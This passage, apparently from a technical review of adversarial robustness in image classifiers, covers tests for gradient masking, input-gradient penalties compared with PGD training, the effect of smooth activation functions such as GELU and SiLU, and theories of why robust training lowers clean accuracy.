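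Those seven defences obstructed the gradient by design, for example with a processing step that has no derivative or with random changes to the image. A gradient penalty adds no such component to the network, so any masking would have to develop during training. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masking, whether it is built in or develops during training, though none is conclusive.

| Test | Sign of masking | What a pass leaves open |
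|---|---|---|
| Compare one gradient step with many | One step does more damage | The gradient may mislead both attacks |
| Compare PGD with attacks that cannot use the network's gradients | PGD does less damage | The other attacks may simply be weak |
| Remove the limit on the perturbation | Some accuracy remains | PGD may still fail within the usual radius |
| Increase the radius | Accuracy does not fall | A misled attack can also improve with more room |
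| Try 100,000 or more random perturbations | Random search succeeds where PGD fails | Harmful perturbations may be too rare to hit by chance |

Carlini and colleagues published a fuller checklist in 2019. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), it calls for evaluators to adapt their attacks to the defence, use several kinds of attack and verify that each has converged. An attack can seem to have converged when it has never moved. In the flat-region example, 200 steps from x = 0 achieve no more than 100 steps do.

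Researchers still run these checks on new defences. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for stronger attacks, for radii up to 64/255 and for AutoAttack. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that AutoAttack is unlikely to overstate robustness, because one of its attacks needs no gradients. That is a good reason to prefer AutoAttack to PGD alone, although the gradient-free attack can still miss harmful perturbations.

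### Masked networks and weak networks

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, applied several of these tests to CIFAR-10 networks. Three of the networks were trained with a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, at different strengths λ. Gomes considered these three prime candidates for masking because their training minimises gradients directly. The table gives accuracy at 8/255 for some of the networks. The gradient-free attack here estimates slopes from the network's outputs at random nearby points.

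| Training | Clean | One step | PGD | Gradient-free | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, radius 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 0.1 | 77.5% | 12.0% | 4.5% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 1 | 63.5% | 18.5% | 13.0% | 22.0% | 10.0% |
| One-step attacks, radius 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient clipping | 93.0% | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
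| Feature Scatter | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% |

The Jacobian-penalised networks turned out to be weak, with no sign of gradient masking. PGD lowers their accuracy more than the gradient-free attack does, and AutoAttack lowers it by at most three further points. The accuracies come in steps of half a point, which suggests a sample of about 200 images, so a gap of three points could be due to chance.

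The last three rows show examples of masking. The network trained on one-step attacks classifies images better after a one-step attack than before it, but PGD reduces its accuracy to zero. Gradient clipping, which is ordinary training with a limit on the size of the weight updates, produced a network that easily passes the gradient-free test but has no robustness under AutoAttack. PGD with no limit on the perturbation reduced every network in the table to zero accuracy, so that test did not detect masking in any of the three.

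Gradient size was a poor indicator of masking. The average gradient norm was 0.74 in the network trained on one-step attacks, 0.10 with gradient clipping and 0.02 with Feature Scatter. It was also 0.02 with PGD training at 8/255. Where masking was severe, the loss typically rose steeply near the image and then fell again, so the gradient was large but misleading. An input-gradient penalty discourages large gradients at the clean image, which makes this form of masking less likely.

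Gomes proposed a test that needs less computation: measuring the cosine similarity between the perturbations found by one-step and PGD attacks. The similarity was 0.72 for PGD training, between 0.58 and 0.67 for the Jacobian penalty, and 0.07 for the network trained on one-step attacks. However, an ordinary network without gradient masking scored 0.06. Durgule likewise found that the average loss during an attack followed similar curves in PGD-trained networks with very different robust accuracies. Such measurements can help explain why an attack fails, but they cannot replace testing with a stronger attack.

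The Jacobian networks cannot show whether penalizing the loss gradient, which also rewards extreme confidence, causes masking. Lee and Chandrakasan tested for this on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. When a standard attack failed on an image, they tried again with a loss aimed at the second most likely category, smooth substitutes for ReLU and max-pooling when computing gradients, and better starting points for PGD.

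| Training | PGD accuracy, standard | PGD accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty | 12.80% | 12.79% |
| PGD | 65.58% | 64.82% |
| Spectral normalisation | 7.50% | 2.25% |

Most of the apparent robustness from spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can amplify its input, was an artefact of a faulty attack. This was true of almost none of the robustness from the gradient penalty, although this network had little robustness to begin with. The attacks used only nine gradient computations per run, so a longer attack might have lowered all the robustness figures.

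### Attacks on penalised networks

Early papers reported that networks trained with input-gradient penalties were robust, but the attacks they used were too weak to rule out gradient masking. Ororbia and colleagues, Seck and colleagues, and Ross and Doshi-Velez all measured accuracy under one-step attacks, and Lyu and colleagues used only random noise.

The same experiments provide some indirect evidence against masking. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) explains that defensive distillation made the gradients vanish on MNIST and notMNIST. The one-step attack therefore usually left the images unchanged, so these images didn't fool other networks either. When the attack aimed at a chosen wrong category instead, the gradients no longer vanished and the distilled networks were vulnerable.

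Images perturbed to fool the penalised networks also fooled all the other networks, so the penalised networks' gradients must have carried information about what separates the categories. But an informative gradient can still fail to point towards the smallest perturbation that would fool the network.

Finlay and Oberman ran the first demanding test. They attacked 1,000 images per dataset with four methods and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The methods were PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, the gradient-free Boundary attack and LogBarrier, a non-local attack that does not depend on the gradient at the clean image. PGD found the smallest perturbation for most images, but another method did better on a significant portion, so PGD alone would have overstated robustness. The paper gives only the combined results, so it is unclear how large the overstatement would have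 been, or whether it would have been larger for penalised networks.

Their estimated safe distances provide a second check, because masking does not inflate them the way it inflates the distance at which attacks succeed. The table gives average ℓ2 distances on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Estimated safe distance | Smallest perturbation found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0.12 |
| PGD, radius 8/255 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
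| Squared ℓ2 penalty, λ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

If the estimates are right, the penalised network's true average lies between 0.50 and 0.81, well above anything the ordinary network achieves. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the penalty produced real robustness to ℓ2 attacks. The sampling behind the estimates could miss a narrow, steep region, and the attacks predate AutoAttack.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran the most thorough checks, on the penalised Swin transformer whose curvature they measured. The attacks below all used ImageNet images and an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255.

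| Attack | Accuracy of the penalised transformer |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 51.58% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 54% |
| PGD images transferred from the PGD-trained transformer | 63.59% |
| PGD, 100 steps, moving in proportion to the gradient instead of by its signs | 65% |

Measured against AutoAttack, PGD overestimated the network's robustness by only 2.4 points. The transferred images reduced accuracy less than a direct attack did, as expected when the network's own gradients are useful to an attacker. That comparison used only one source network, and another might have produced more effective images.

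Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's gradient-based components from 100 to 200 raised the attack's success rate by only 0.02 percentage points. The attacks had therefore not run out of steps, though they could still have been stuck. Adding attacks with a different loss and a different search method raised the success rate by 0.08 points, which makes a general failure of the attacks less likely. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbation radius grew.

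None of these attacks was designed for this defence. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues relied on AutoAttack's variety to meet that item of the checklist. A more demanding test would target the penalty's known weakness, which is that the loss curves more sharply away from the clean image.

Their CIFAR-10 experiment is smaller but uses a convolutional network, a ResNet-18, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Replacing 50-step PGD with AutoAttack lowered the penalised network's accuracy by 7.1 points, from 46.66 to 39.60 percent, and the PGD-trained network's by 6.8 points, from 48.85 to 42.05 percent. If the penalty caused much more gradient masking than PGD training does, the penalised network's accuracy should have dropped by clearly more than the other's.

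### Masking under PGD training

PGD training lowers the loss at the points its attack reaches. The loss can fall because the harmful perturbations are gone or because the attack no longer finds them, and the second happens most easily when the attack has few steps. One-step training can fail completely this way, which is called catastrophic overfitting. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that a one-step method has 43.17 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 8/255 and zero at 12/255.

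An attack that takes more steps is less likely to fail because of misleading gradients. Athalye and colleagues concluded that PGD training does not cause obfuscated gradients. Their iterative attacks fooled PGD-trained classifiers on some images, but this did not contradict the robustness that Mądry and colleagues had reported. The original evaluation had already covered all five warning signs of obfuscated gradients.

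Milder masking is still possible. Qin and colleagues' PGD-trained network was eight points less accurate under a strong attack than under a weak one. In Gomes's benchmark, a network trained with PGD at 16/255 had 38 percent accuracy under PGD at 8/255, 36 percent under the gradient-free attack and 33 percent under AutoAttack. A gradient-free attack doing more damage than PGD is one warning sign of masking, but the two-point gap here is well within the sampling error.

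Variants of adversarial training can mask far more. Feature Scatter also trains on perturbed images but chooses them by a different criterion, and its accuracy was 67.5 percent under PGD but only 39 percent under AutoAttack. Gomes identified six masked networks, of which five had trained on perturbed images and none had trained with a gradient penalty.

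## Why the activation function changes the result

Kinks in a ReLU network interfere with a gradient penalty far more than with PGD training. PGD can adjust to a kink after the image crosses it, but an exact penalty uses only the gradient at the clean image.

### ReLU, GELU and SiLU

An activation function acts on each unit's weighted sum z before the next layer receives it. The three functions in this comparison are:

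- ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
- GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z
- SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), also known as Swish

For large positive or negative z, the three activation functions are almost the same. Near zero, ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, while the slopes of the other two rise gradually.

| z | ReLU slope | GELU slope | SiLU slope |
|---|---|---|---|
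| −1 | 0 | −0.08 | 0.07 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.93 |

ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) derives a maximum of about 0.80 for GELU's second derivative. The maximum for SiLU is 0.5.

A ReLU unit passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches from one to the other, the network is a chain of weighted sums, so each score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. When a unit switches, the weights change abruptly. The scores are therefore piecewise linear in the pixels. The classic ResNets use ReLU, but according to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU are now the norm in new architectures.

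### What a kink does to the penalty

Suppose a network takes one pixel x as input and has one hidden unit, and its score is 3·act(2x + b), where act is the activation function and b is the bias. The image has x = 0.5. The table gives the slope of the score with respect to x, and the rate at which that slope changes as b increases.

| Bias b | Unit's input | ReLU slope | Its rate of change | GELU slope | Its rate of change |
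|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 6.50 | 1.45 |
| −0.95 | 0.05 | 6 | 0 | 3.24 | 4.78 |
| −1.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 2.76 | 4.78 |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 1.45 |

With ReLU, lowering b from −0.95 to −1.05 cuts the slope from 6 to zero. The penalty's derivative with respect to b is zero on both sides of this jump, so gradient descent on the penalty does not lower b. At b = −1.05 the penalty is zero, but raising the pixel by just over 0.025, which is within the 8/255 radius, switches the unit on and restores the slope of 6. With GELU, the slope at b = −1.05 is 2.76, because the function starts to bend before the unit's input reaches zero. The penalty therefore reflects some of the nearby steepness, and its derivative gives gradient descent a direction in which to move b.

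*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) derives the more general result that, in a ReLU network, a penalty on the gradient of a score gives the biases no training signal. A penalty on the gradient of the loss does, because the biases affect the predicted probabilities, but that signal contains no information about nearby kinks. Etmann observed both cases in a small ReLU network fitted to a sine curve. The penalty's derivative with respect to a hidden bias was zero when the penalty used the output's gradient and nonzero when it used the loss gradient. Both penalties jumped at the same places, but Etmann expected the jumps to cause little trouble in practice because training averages over a batch.

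A smooth activation function helps only if its bend around zero is wide enough. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) tested a version of GELU that approaches ReLU as a parameter β grows, using a penalty on the gradient with respect to the weights rather than the pixels. Accuracy fell as β rose only when the penalty was applied, and at large β it was lower than with ReLU itself. At large β, the second derivative of this GELU is large only when a unit's input is within about 1/β of zero, so a few units produce very strong signals and the rest almost none.

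### The ResNet-50 experiment

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the effect of the activation function using a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, that already classified ImageNet well. They replaced every ReLU with GELU in one copy and with SiLU in another, which reduced clean accuracy to zero, then fine-tuned both for three epochs to restore it. They fine-tuned the ReLU network in the same way, with the same random seed. They then trained one copy of each network with three-step PGD and another with the unsquared ℓ1 penalty, using the same recipe for 50 epochs. They kept batch normalisation in evaluation mode throughout, which fixes its rescaling, to avoid obscuring the effect of the activation function.

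The classification loss and the penalty had equal weights. The penalty already includes the radius as a factor, so this matches the strength that the first-order formula gives for a radius of 4/255. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack at that radius.

| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
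| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| PGD | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| PGD | GELU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| PGD | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points under the penalty but by only one point under PGD training. Under the penalty, the ReLU network's clean accuracy fell sharply during training while its robust accuracy barely rose. Both ended up low, so a trade-off between them does not fully explain the result. The optimiser failed to find weights that satisfied both parts of the objective, even though PGD training found far better weights for a ReLU ResNet-50.

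Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure to the gradient of a ReLU network not being differentiable, which means gradient descent on a penalty built from that gradient is not guaranteed to work. Ordinary training of ReLU networks also lacks this guarantee, yet it works very well. The important difference is probably that the ordinary loss is continuous across a kink, while the penalty jumps. The experiment establishes that the activation function matters, but it does not test this mechanism. It also covers only one penalty strength, with one result per combination. Chance could explain the one-point differences under PGD training, but could hardly explain a 23-point gap.

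### Optimisers and warm-up

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found the penalty very sensitive to the optimiser. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam scale the update to each weight by the recent size of its gradients. With a non-adaptive optimiser, or with too high a learning rate, performance collapsed even in smooth networks when the penalty was strong enough to rival PGD training. They attribute this to the drastic change in the size of the input gradient at the start of training. They measured an average ℓ1 norm of 3,013 for this gradient in a published ResNet-50 with ordinary training and 57 in one with adversarial training, so a network that starts from ordinary weights has to reduce the norm greatly.

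The recipe therefore used AdamW, a variant of Adam, and raised the penalty's weight linearly over the first five epochs. It also began with a warm-up, during which the learning rate climbed from 10⁻⁵ for the Swin transformer and from 10⁻⁶ for the ResNet-50 runs. The Swin transformer's main learning rate was half that of the PGD recipe, while the ResNet-50 runs kept the full rate. A lower rate might have prevented the ReLU network's failure, but the paper reports no such run. It also gives no accuracies for the optimisers that failed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

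This sensitivity may also explain the penalty's poor record. Earlier researchers may have blamed strong penalties for ruining a network when the cause was their optimiser settings.

### ReLU networks that trained successfully

Finlay and Oberman had trained ReLU networks with a gradient penalty five years earlier, and those networks did not collapse. With the strongest penalty against ℓ∞ attacks, their CIFAR-10 network had 91.0 percent clean accuracy and 41.3 percent robust accuracy at 8/255, measured with attacks that predate AutoAttack. Several differences between the two studies could explain the contrast.

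Finlay and Oberman's penalty was probably weaker. At their highest setting it is about ‖g‖₁²/3,072, so lowering ‖g‖₁ by a small amount lowers the penalty by ‖g‖₁/1,536 times that amount. For the unsquared penalty at radius 8/255, the multiplier is 0.031 for every image. The squared penalty therefore reduces the gradient norm less strongly for any image where that norm is below 48, which is probably most images by the end of training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues likewise describe the ReLU network as unable to handle the penalty at the appropriate strength. A weaker penalty is the most plausible explanation, but a proper test would train the same ReLU ResNet-50 at several penalty strengths.

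Squaring the penalty might also help by shrinking the jumps that involve small gradients, but it cannot remove the jumps. In the one-pixel example, the squared penalty still drops from 36 to 0 at the kink. The unsquared form does not cause a collapse by itself, since the GELU and SiLU networks trained well with it. Neither study compares the two forms on the same ReLU network.

Finite differences can replace a jump in the gradient with a gradual change. In the one-pixel example with ReLU, measuring the score at x = 0.5 and x = 0.51 gives an estimated slope that falls steadily from 6 to 0 as b goes from −1 to −1.02. This gives training a signal that exact differentiation does not provide. But the step is short, and at b = −1.05 it does not reach the kink. It is 174 times shorter than the signed step that switched 7.7 percent of the ReLU units in Lee and Chandrakasan's network, so it might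 switch about one unit in 2,000 if the number of switches is proportional to distance.

We can only guess whether that is enough, because Finlay and Oberman compared the speed of finite differences and double backpropagation but not the robustness they produce. The nearest evidence comes from networks trained to satisfy physical equations, whose loss also contains derivatives with respect to the input. *On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning* (2025) shows that automatic differentiation ignores the jump in slope at each kink. The resulting updates moved a ReLU network away from the correct solution even when it started there. The study suggests that inaccurate gradients may be the cause, but it also found the loss surface so noisy that ReLU would be a poor choice even with accurate gradients.

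Only one of these explanations, image size, has direct evidence against it. Finlay and Oberman also trained a ReLU ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the same architecture and dataset as in the later experiment. With a squared ℓ2 penalty, the share of clean images whose correct category was missing from the network's top five answers rose only from 6.9 to 10.3 percent. Large images alone therefore do not make training fail, but they might when combined with a strong penalty, since this network had almost no robustness at 8/255.

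Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the unsquared penalty and kept 77.7 percent clean accuracy. Their paper does not name the activation function, but ResNet-18s normally use ReLU. If this one did, a strong unsquared penalty can work on small images without finite differences.

Kinks in the activation function have not prevented training with input-gradient penalties in other fields. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) applied one to the network that judges an image generator's output. ReLU and leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope below zero, both trained well. Training failed with ELU, whose slope is continuous but whose second derivative jumps, and switching to a similar but smoother function fixed the problem. These results suggest that smoother functions do not always work better, since ReLU is less smooth than ELU.

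### Smooth activations under PGD training

PGD training also benefits from smooth activations, but the size of the gain varies widely between studies. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest gain, for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with one-step attacks at 4/255. Replacing ReLU with SiLU raised accuracy under a 200-step attack from 33.0 to 42.3 percent and clean accuracy by 0.9 points. The 23-point gain under the gradient penalty is about two and a half times as large as this nine-point gain in robust accuracy.

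To find the cause, Xie and colleagues kept ReLU in the forward pass but used the slope of parametric softplus, a smooth function, in the backward pass.

| Where training used the smooth slope | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Finding the perturbation | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Updating the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

The smooth slope improved both the attack and the weight updates. Using softplus in the forward pass as well brought robust accuracy to 38.7 percent. A smooth function that outputs zero for all negative inputs reached 40.3 percent, so the benefit does not depend on nonzero outputs for those inputs. A second attack step raised the ReLU network's robust accuracy by only 0.6 points, so it is hard to attribute the much smaller gain in the later ResNet-50 experiment to its three-step attack alone.

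On CIFAR-10, GELU improved robust accuracy by 0.7 points and softplus by 2.3, but SiLU and ELU made it significantly worse. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) used ten-step PGD and found that the activation function mainly affected robust overfitting. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 for a ResNet-18, with early stopping and at the end of training.

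| Activation | CIFAR-10, early stopping | CIFAR-10, end | CIFAR-100, early stopping | CIFAR-100, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 51.06% | 49.25% | 25.91% | 18.81% |
| GELU | 50.15% | 49.31% | 26.33% | 21.56% |
| SiLU | 49.41% | 48.91% | 25.82% | 24.29% |

SiLU loses much less robustness than ReLU late in training, but has no advantage with early stopping. Singla and colleagues attribute the difference to how sharply the activation function bends. Smoothness was not necessary for the improvement. A leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.5 for negative inputs has a kink, but its robust accuracy differed by only 4 points between training and test images, compared with 33 for ReLU.

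Recent studies agree that the choice of activation function matters but disagree about which is best. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) compared ReLU with ten alternatives and found that CeLU, a smooth relative of ELU, gave higher clean and robust accuracy when training used PGD with many steps. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a recent form of adversarial training. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.37 percent with ReLU, 51.69 percent with GELU and 48.08 percent with SiLU. It rose to 54.79 percent with a sharpened SiLU, whose maximum second derivative was 7 instead of 0.5. Across two datasets, two architectures and three training methods, they got the best results with a maximum between 4 and 10, but they ran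 each setting only once.

All of these later studies used adversarial training. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the gradient-penalty half of the ResNet-50 experiment. The range Yu and colleagues recommend may not suit a gradient penalty, which depends on the second derivative much more directly than adversarial training does.

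## Why clean accuracy falls under both methods

Networks trained with PGD or with a strong gradient penalty misclassify more unmodified images than ordinary networks do. Researchers disagree about whether this loss comes from the images themselves, from a shortage of training data or from the training methods. If the images are the cause, no training method can avoid the loss.

### The size of the loss

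Papers on robust training rarely report how an ordinary network would score on the same images. VanillaBench (Bunzel, July 2026) compares the clean accuracy of each of 186 robust networks from RobustBench with that of several ordinary classifiers. These included the best and the median classifier on public leaderboards, the best one available when the robust network came out, and an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

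| Dataset and limit | Networks | All, against best ordinary | All, against similar architecture | Ten most robust, against median ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.01 | 7.59 | 5.05 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.90 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.47 | 17.47 | 15.13 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.88 | 8.52 | 4.56 |

The ten most robust networks in each category are between 4.6 and 15.1 points less accurate on clean images than the median ordinary classifier trained without extra data. Comparing similar architectures comes closest to isolating the accuracy lost to robust training itself. For 94 networks, Bunzel had no published figure for the exact architecture and used one for a related architecture instead. With exact matches only, the average loss is between 4.0 and 14.0 points.

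The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk since 2020, though not steadily. The next table compares the average robust network of each year with the best ordinary classifier up to that year.

| Year | CIFAR-10 (ℓ∞), robust average | Loss | ImageNet, robust average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 6.43 | – | – |
| 2019 | 86.99% | 12.38 | 62.56% | 24.98 |
| 2020 | 84.56% | 14.94 | 60.25% | 29.95 |
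| 2021 | 88.39% | 11.11 | – | – |
| 2022 | 87.50% | 12.00 | 72.64% | 18.36 |
| 2023 | 93.16% | 6.34 | 75.88% | 15.12 |
| 2024 | 91.42% | 8.08 | 77.35% | 13.65 |

Some of the improvement on ImageNet probably comes from better architectures, because recent entries use modern convolutional networks and transformers. The newest network in the collection dates from 2024. Bunzel also treats every entry as adversarially trained, so these figures don't measure how much a gradient penalty lowers clean accuracy.

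### Predictive features that an attacker can reverse

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known argument that the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. It constructs a classification problem in which the most accurate classifier has to rely on features that an attacker can reverse.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y in 95 percent of cases and −y in the rest. The other d features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = 3/√d. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, and the sign of any one of them matches the label only 51.2 percent of the time. Their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87 percent of the time.

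Suppose an attacker may change every feature by up to 0.06, or 2η. Moving all the weak features by this amount against the label shifts the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and a classifier that relies on this average is then wrong 99.87 percent of the time. The same attack only moves x₁ from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses x₁ alone has 95 percent accuracy with or without the attack.

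No classifier can combine the advantages of both. After the attack, a typical example has a correct x₁ and reversed weak features, so it looks exactly like a clean example of the opposite class with a wrong x₁. The classifier has to give both the same answer, so it gets one wrong. Examples with a correct x₁ are 19 times as common as those with a wrong one, so giving up one point of clean accuracy can gain at most 19 points of robust accuracy. By Theorem 2.1 of the paper, 99 percent clean accuracy allows at most 19 percent robust accuracy, and 96 percent allows at most 76. More training data can't raise this limit, because it follows from the data distribution.

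The theorem covers every classifier, including one trained with a gradient penalty. In a linear classifier, the penalty removes the weak features for much the same reason that PGD training does. Adding a weight of 1 to a weak feature raises the correct class's average lead by 0.03 and the ℓ1 norm of the gradient by 1. If the loss falls by as much as the lead rises and the penalty coefficient is 0.06, this lowers the loss by 0.03 but adds a penalty of 0.06. The same weight on x₁ raises the average lead by 0.90, which is more than the added penalty, so the classifier keeps x₁.

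Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in linear classifiers that tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while robust training ignored them. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness. This is good evidence that real images contain such features, but it does not show how much of a deep network's loss of clean accuracy they explain, since a deep network can combine pixels in ways a linear classifier cannot.

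### Errors near the decision boundary

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) expresses robust error as the sum of two parts. Natural error is the share of clean images the network misclassifies. Boundary error is the share it classifies correctly but that an allowed perturbation can push across the decision boundary, changing the predicted category.

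"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" (Zhang et al., 2019) splits robust error into natural error and boundary error, which counts correctly classified inputs within ε of the decision boundary. It also gives an example in which reducing one must increase the other. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct category alternates every ε. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100 percent. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary, so its robust error equals its natural error, which is 50 percent.

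Their training method, TRADES, puts a separate term in the loss for each kind of error:

min_θ average over (x, y) of [ L(f(x), y) + β · max_{‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε} L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's output for the clean image and f(x′) is its output for a perturbed one. Zhang and colleagues write the weight β as 1/λ. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second rewards giving the same output across the allowed region and does not depend on the label, so a network that gave every image the same output would satisfy it. PGD searches for x′ starting from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the gradient of the second term is zero at the clean image.

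Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β. For five of them, the table breaks down the error under a 20-step attack at radius 0.031, about 8/255.

| β | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.69% | 64.78% | 73.47% |
| 0.4 | 12.09% | 46.41% | 58.50% |
| 1 | 12.99% | 42.33% | 55.32% |
| 3 | 16.18% | 34.15% | 50.33% |
| 5 | 18.28% | 31.08% | 49.36% |

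Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Raising it from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 2.1 points and raises robust accuracy by only 1.0. On MNIST, with a radius of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by only 0.25 points, probably because the digits are easier to tell apart.

Splitting robust error into natural error and boundary error describes the trade-off but doesn't explain it, because the split doesn't imply that natural error must rise when boundary error falls. It does show how TRADES resembles a gradient penalty. Both add to the clean loss a measure of the model's sensitivity to changes in the image, and a large enough weight on that measure favours a nearly constant output. TRADES measures sensitivity across the allowed region around the clean image, while an exact gradient penalty measures it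 only at the clean image.

### Whether the categories are too close together

The examples by Tsipras and Zhang depend on categories that overlap or alternate at the scale of the attack. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real image categories do this. For every training image, they found the nearest image of another category in the ℓ∞ norm.

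The smallest distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different categories is 0.212, well above the 0.062 needed to keep their allowed regions of radius 0.031 from overlapping. For SVHN, which uses the same radius, the smallest distance is 0.094 after excluding three duplicate or very noisy images. Test images are also far from training images of other categories.

Yang and colleagues then proved that if whole categories are this far apart, a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy exists. It assigns each image to the category containing the nearest possible image. With categories 0.212 apart, an attack of 0.031 leaves the image at most 0.031 from its own category and at least 0.181 from any other, so its classification stays the same. The classifier's underlying scores also change gradually, so perfect accuracy does not require a steep function. They concluded that the trade-off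 is not inherent in image classification, and that the construction by Tsipras and colleagues is unrealistic because its categories overlap.

This conclusion is too strong, because a finite sample can look well separated even when the classes overlap. Two examples from the Tsipras construction with 10,000 weak features will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. At a radius of 0.06, the test requires a distance of 0.12, so a dataset of 50,000 such examples would easily pass. Yet no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust on that distribution. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the full distribution.

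Human vision is better evidence that most of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people are about 90 percent accurate under attack, which is much more accurate than the best networks are. But this does not show that a robust classifier can reach 99.5 percent clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues point out that networks outscore people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile features that people ignore.

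For a gradient penalty, the distance between categories also limits how confident a network with small gradients can be. If two training images of different categories are 0.212 apart and the network favors the correct category over the other by m on each, the first category's lead over the second must fall from m to −m between them. The ℓ1 norm of the lead's gradient must therefore reach at least 2m/0.212 somewhere along the way. If the network gives both correct answers a probability of 0.99, m is 4.6 and the gradient norm must reach 43. If the norm can never exceed 10, m is at most 1.06 and the probability at most 0.74.

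Both answers are still correct at 0.74, so flattening the function lowers confidence before it causes errors. But the smaller lead leaves less room for differences between training images and new ones, so some new images will end up on the wrong side of the boundary. A flexible network could in principle avoid this by keeping its steep parts between the training images, where an exact penalty does not apply.

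Similar categories make this problem worse. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) gives the example of dog breeds. A network that responds more strongly to small differences can separate breeds better, but smaller perturbations may then fool it. In a curve fitted to 18 ImageNet networks, the ℓ∞ perturbation needed for a targeted attack falls from about 0.033 to 0.016 as accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent. This is only a correlation across different architectures, but it fits the argument.

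### Too little data

Robust training can also lower clean accuracy because the training set is too small, even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) develops this explanation for linear regression without noise.

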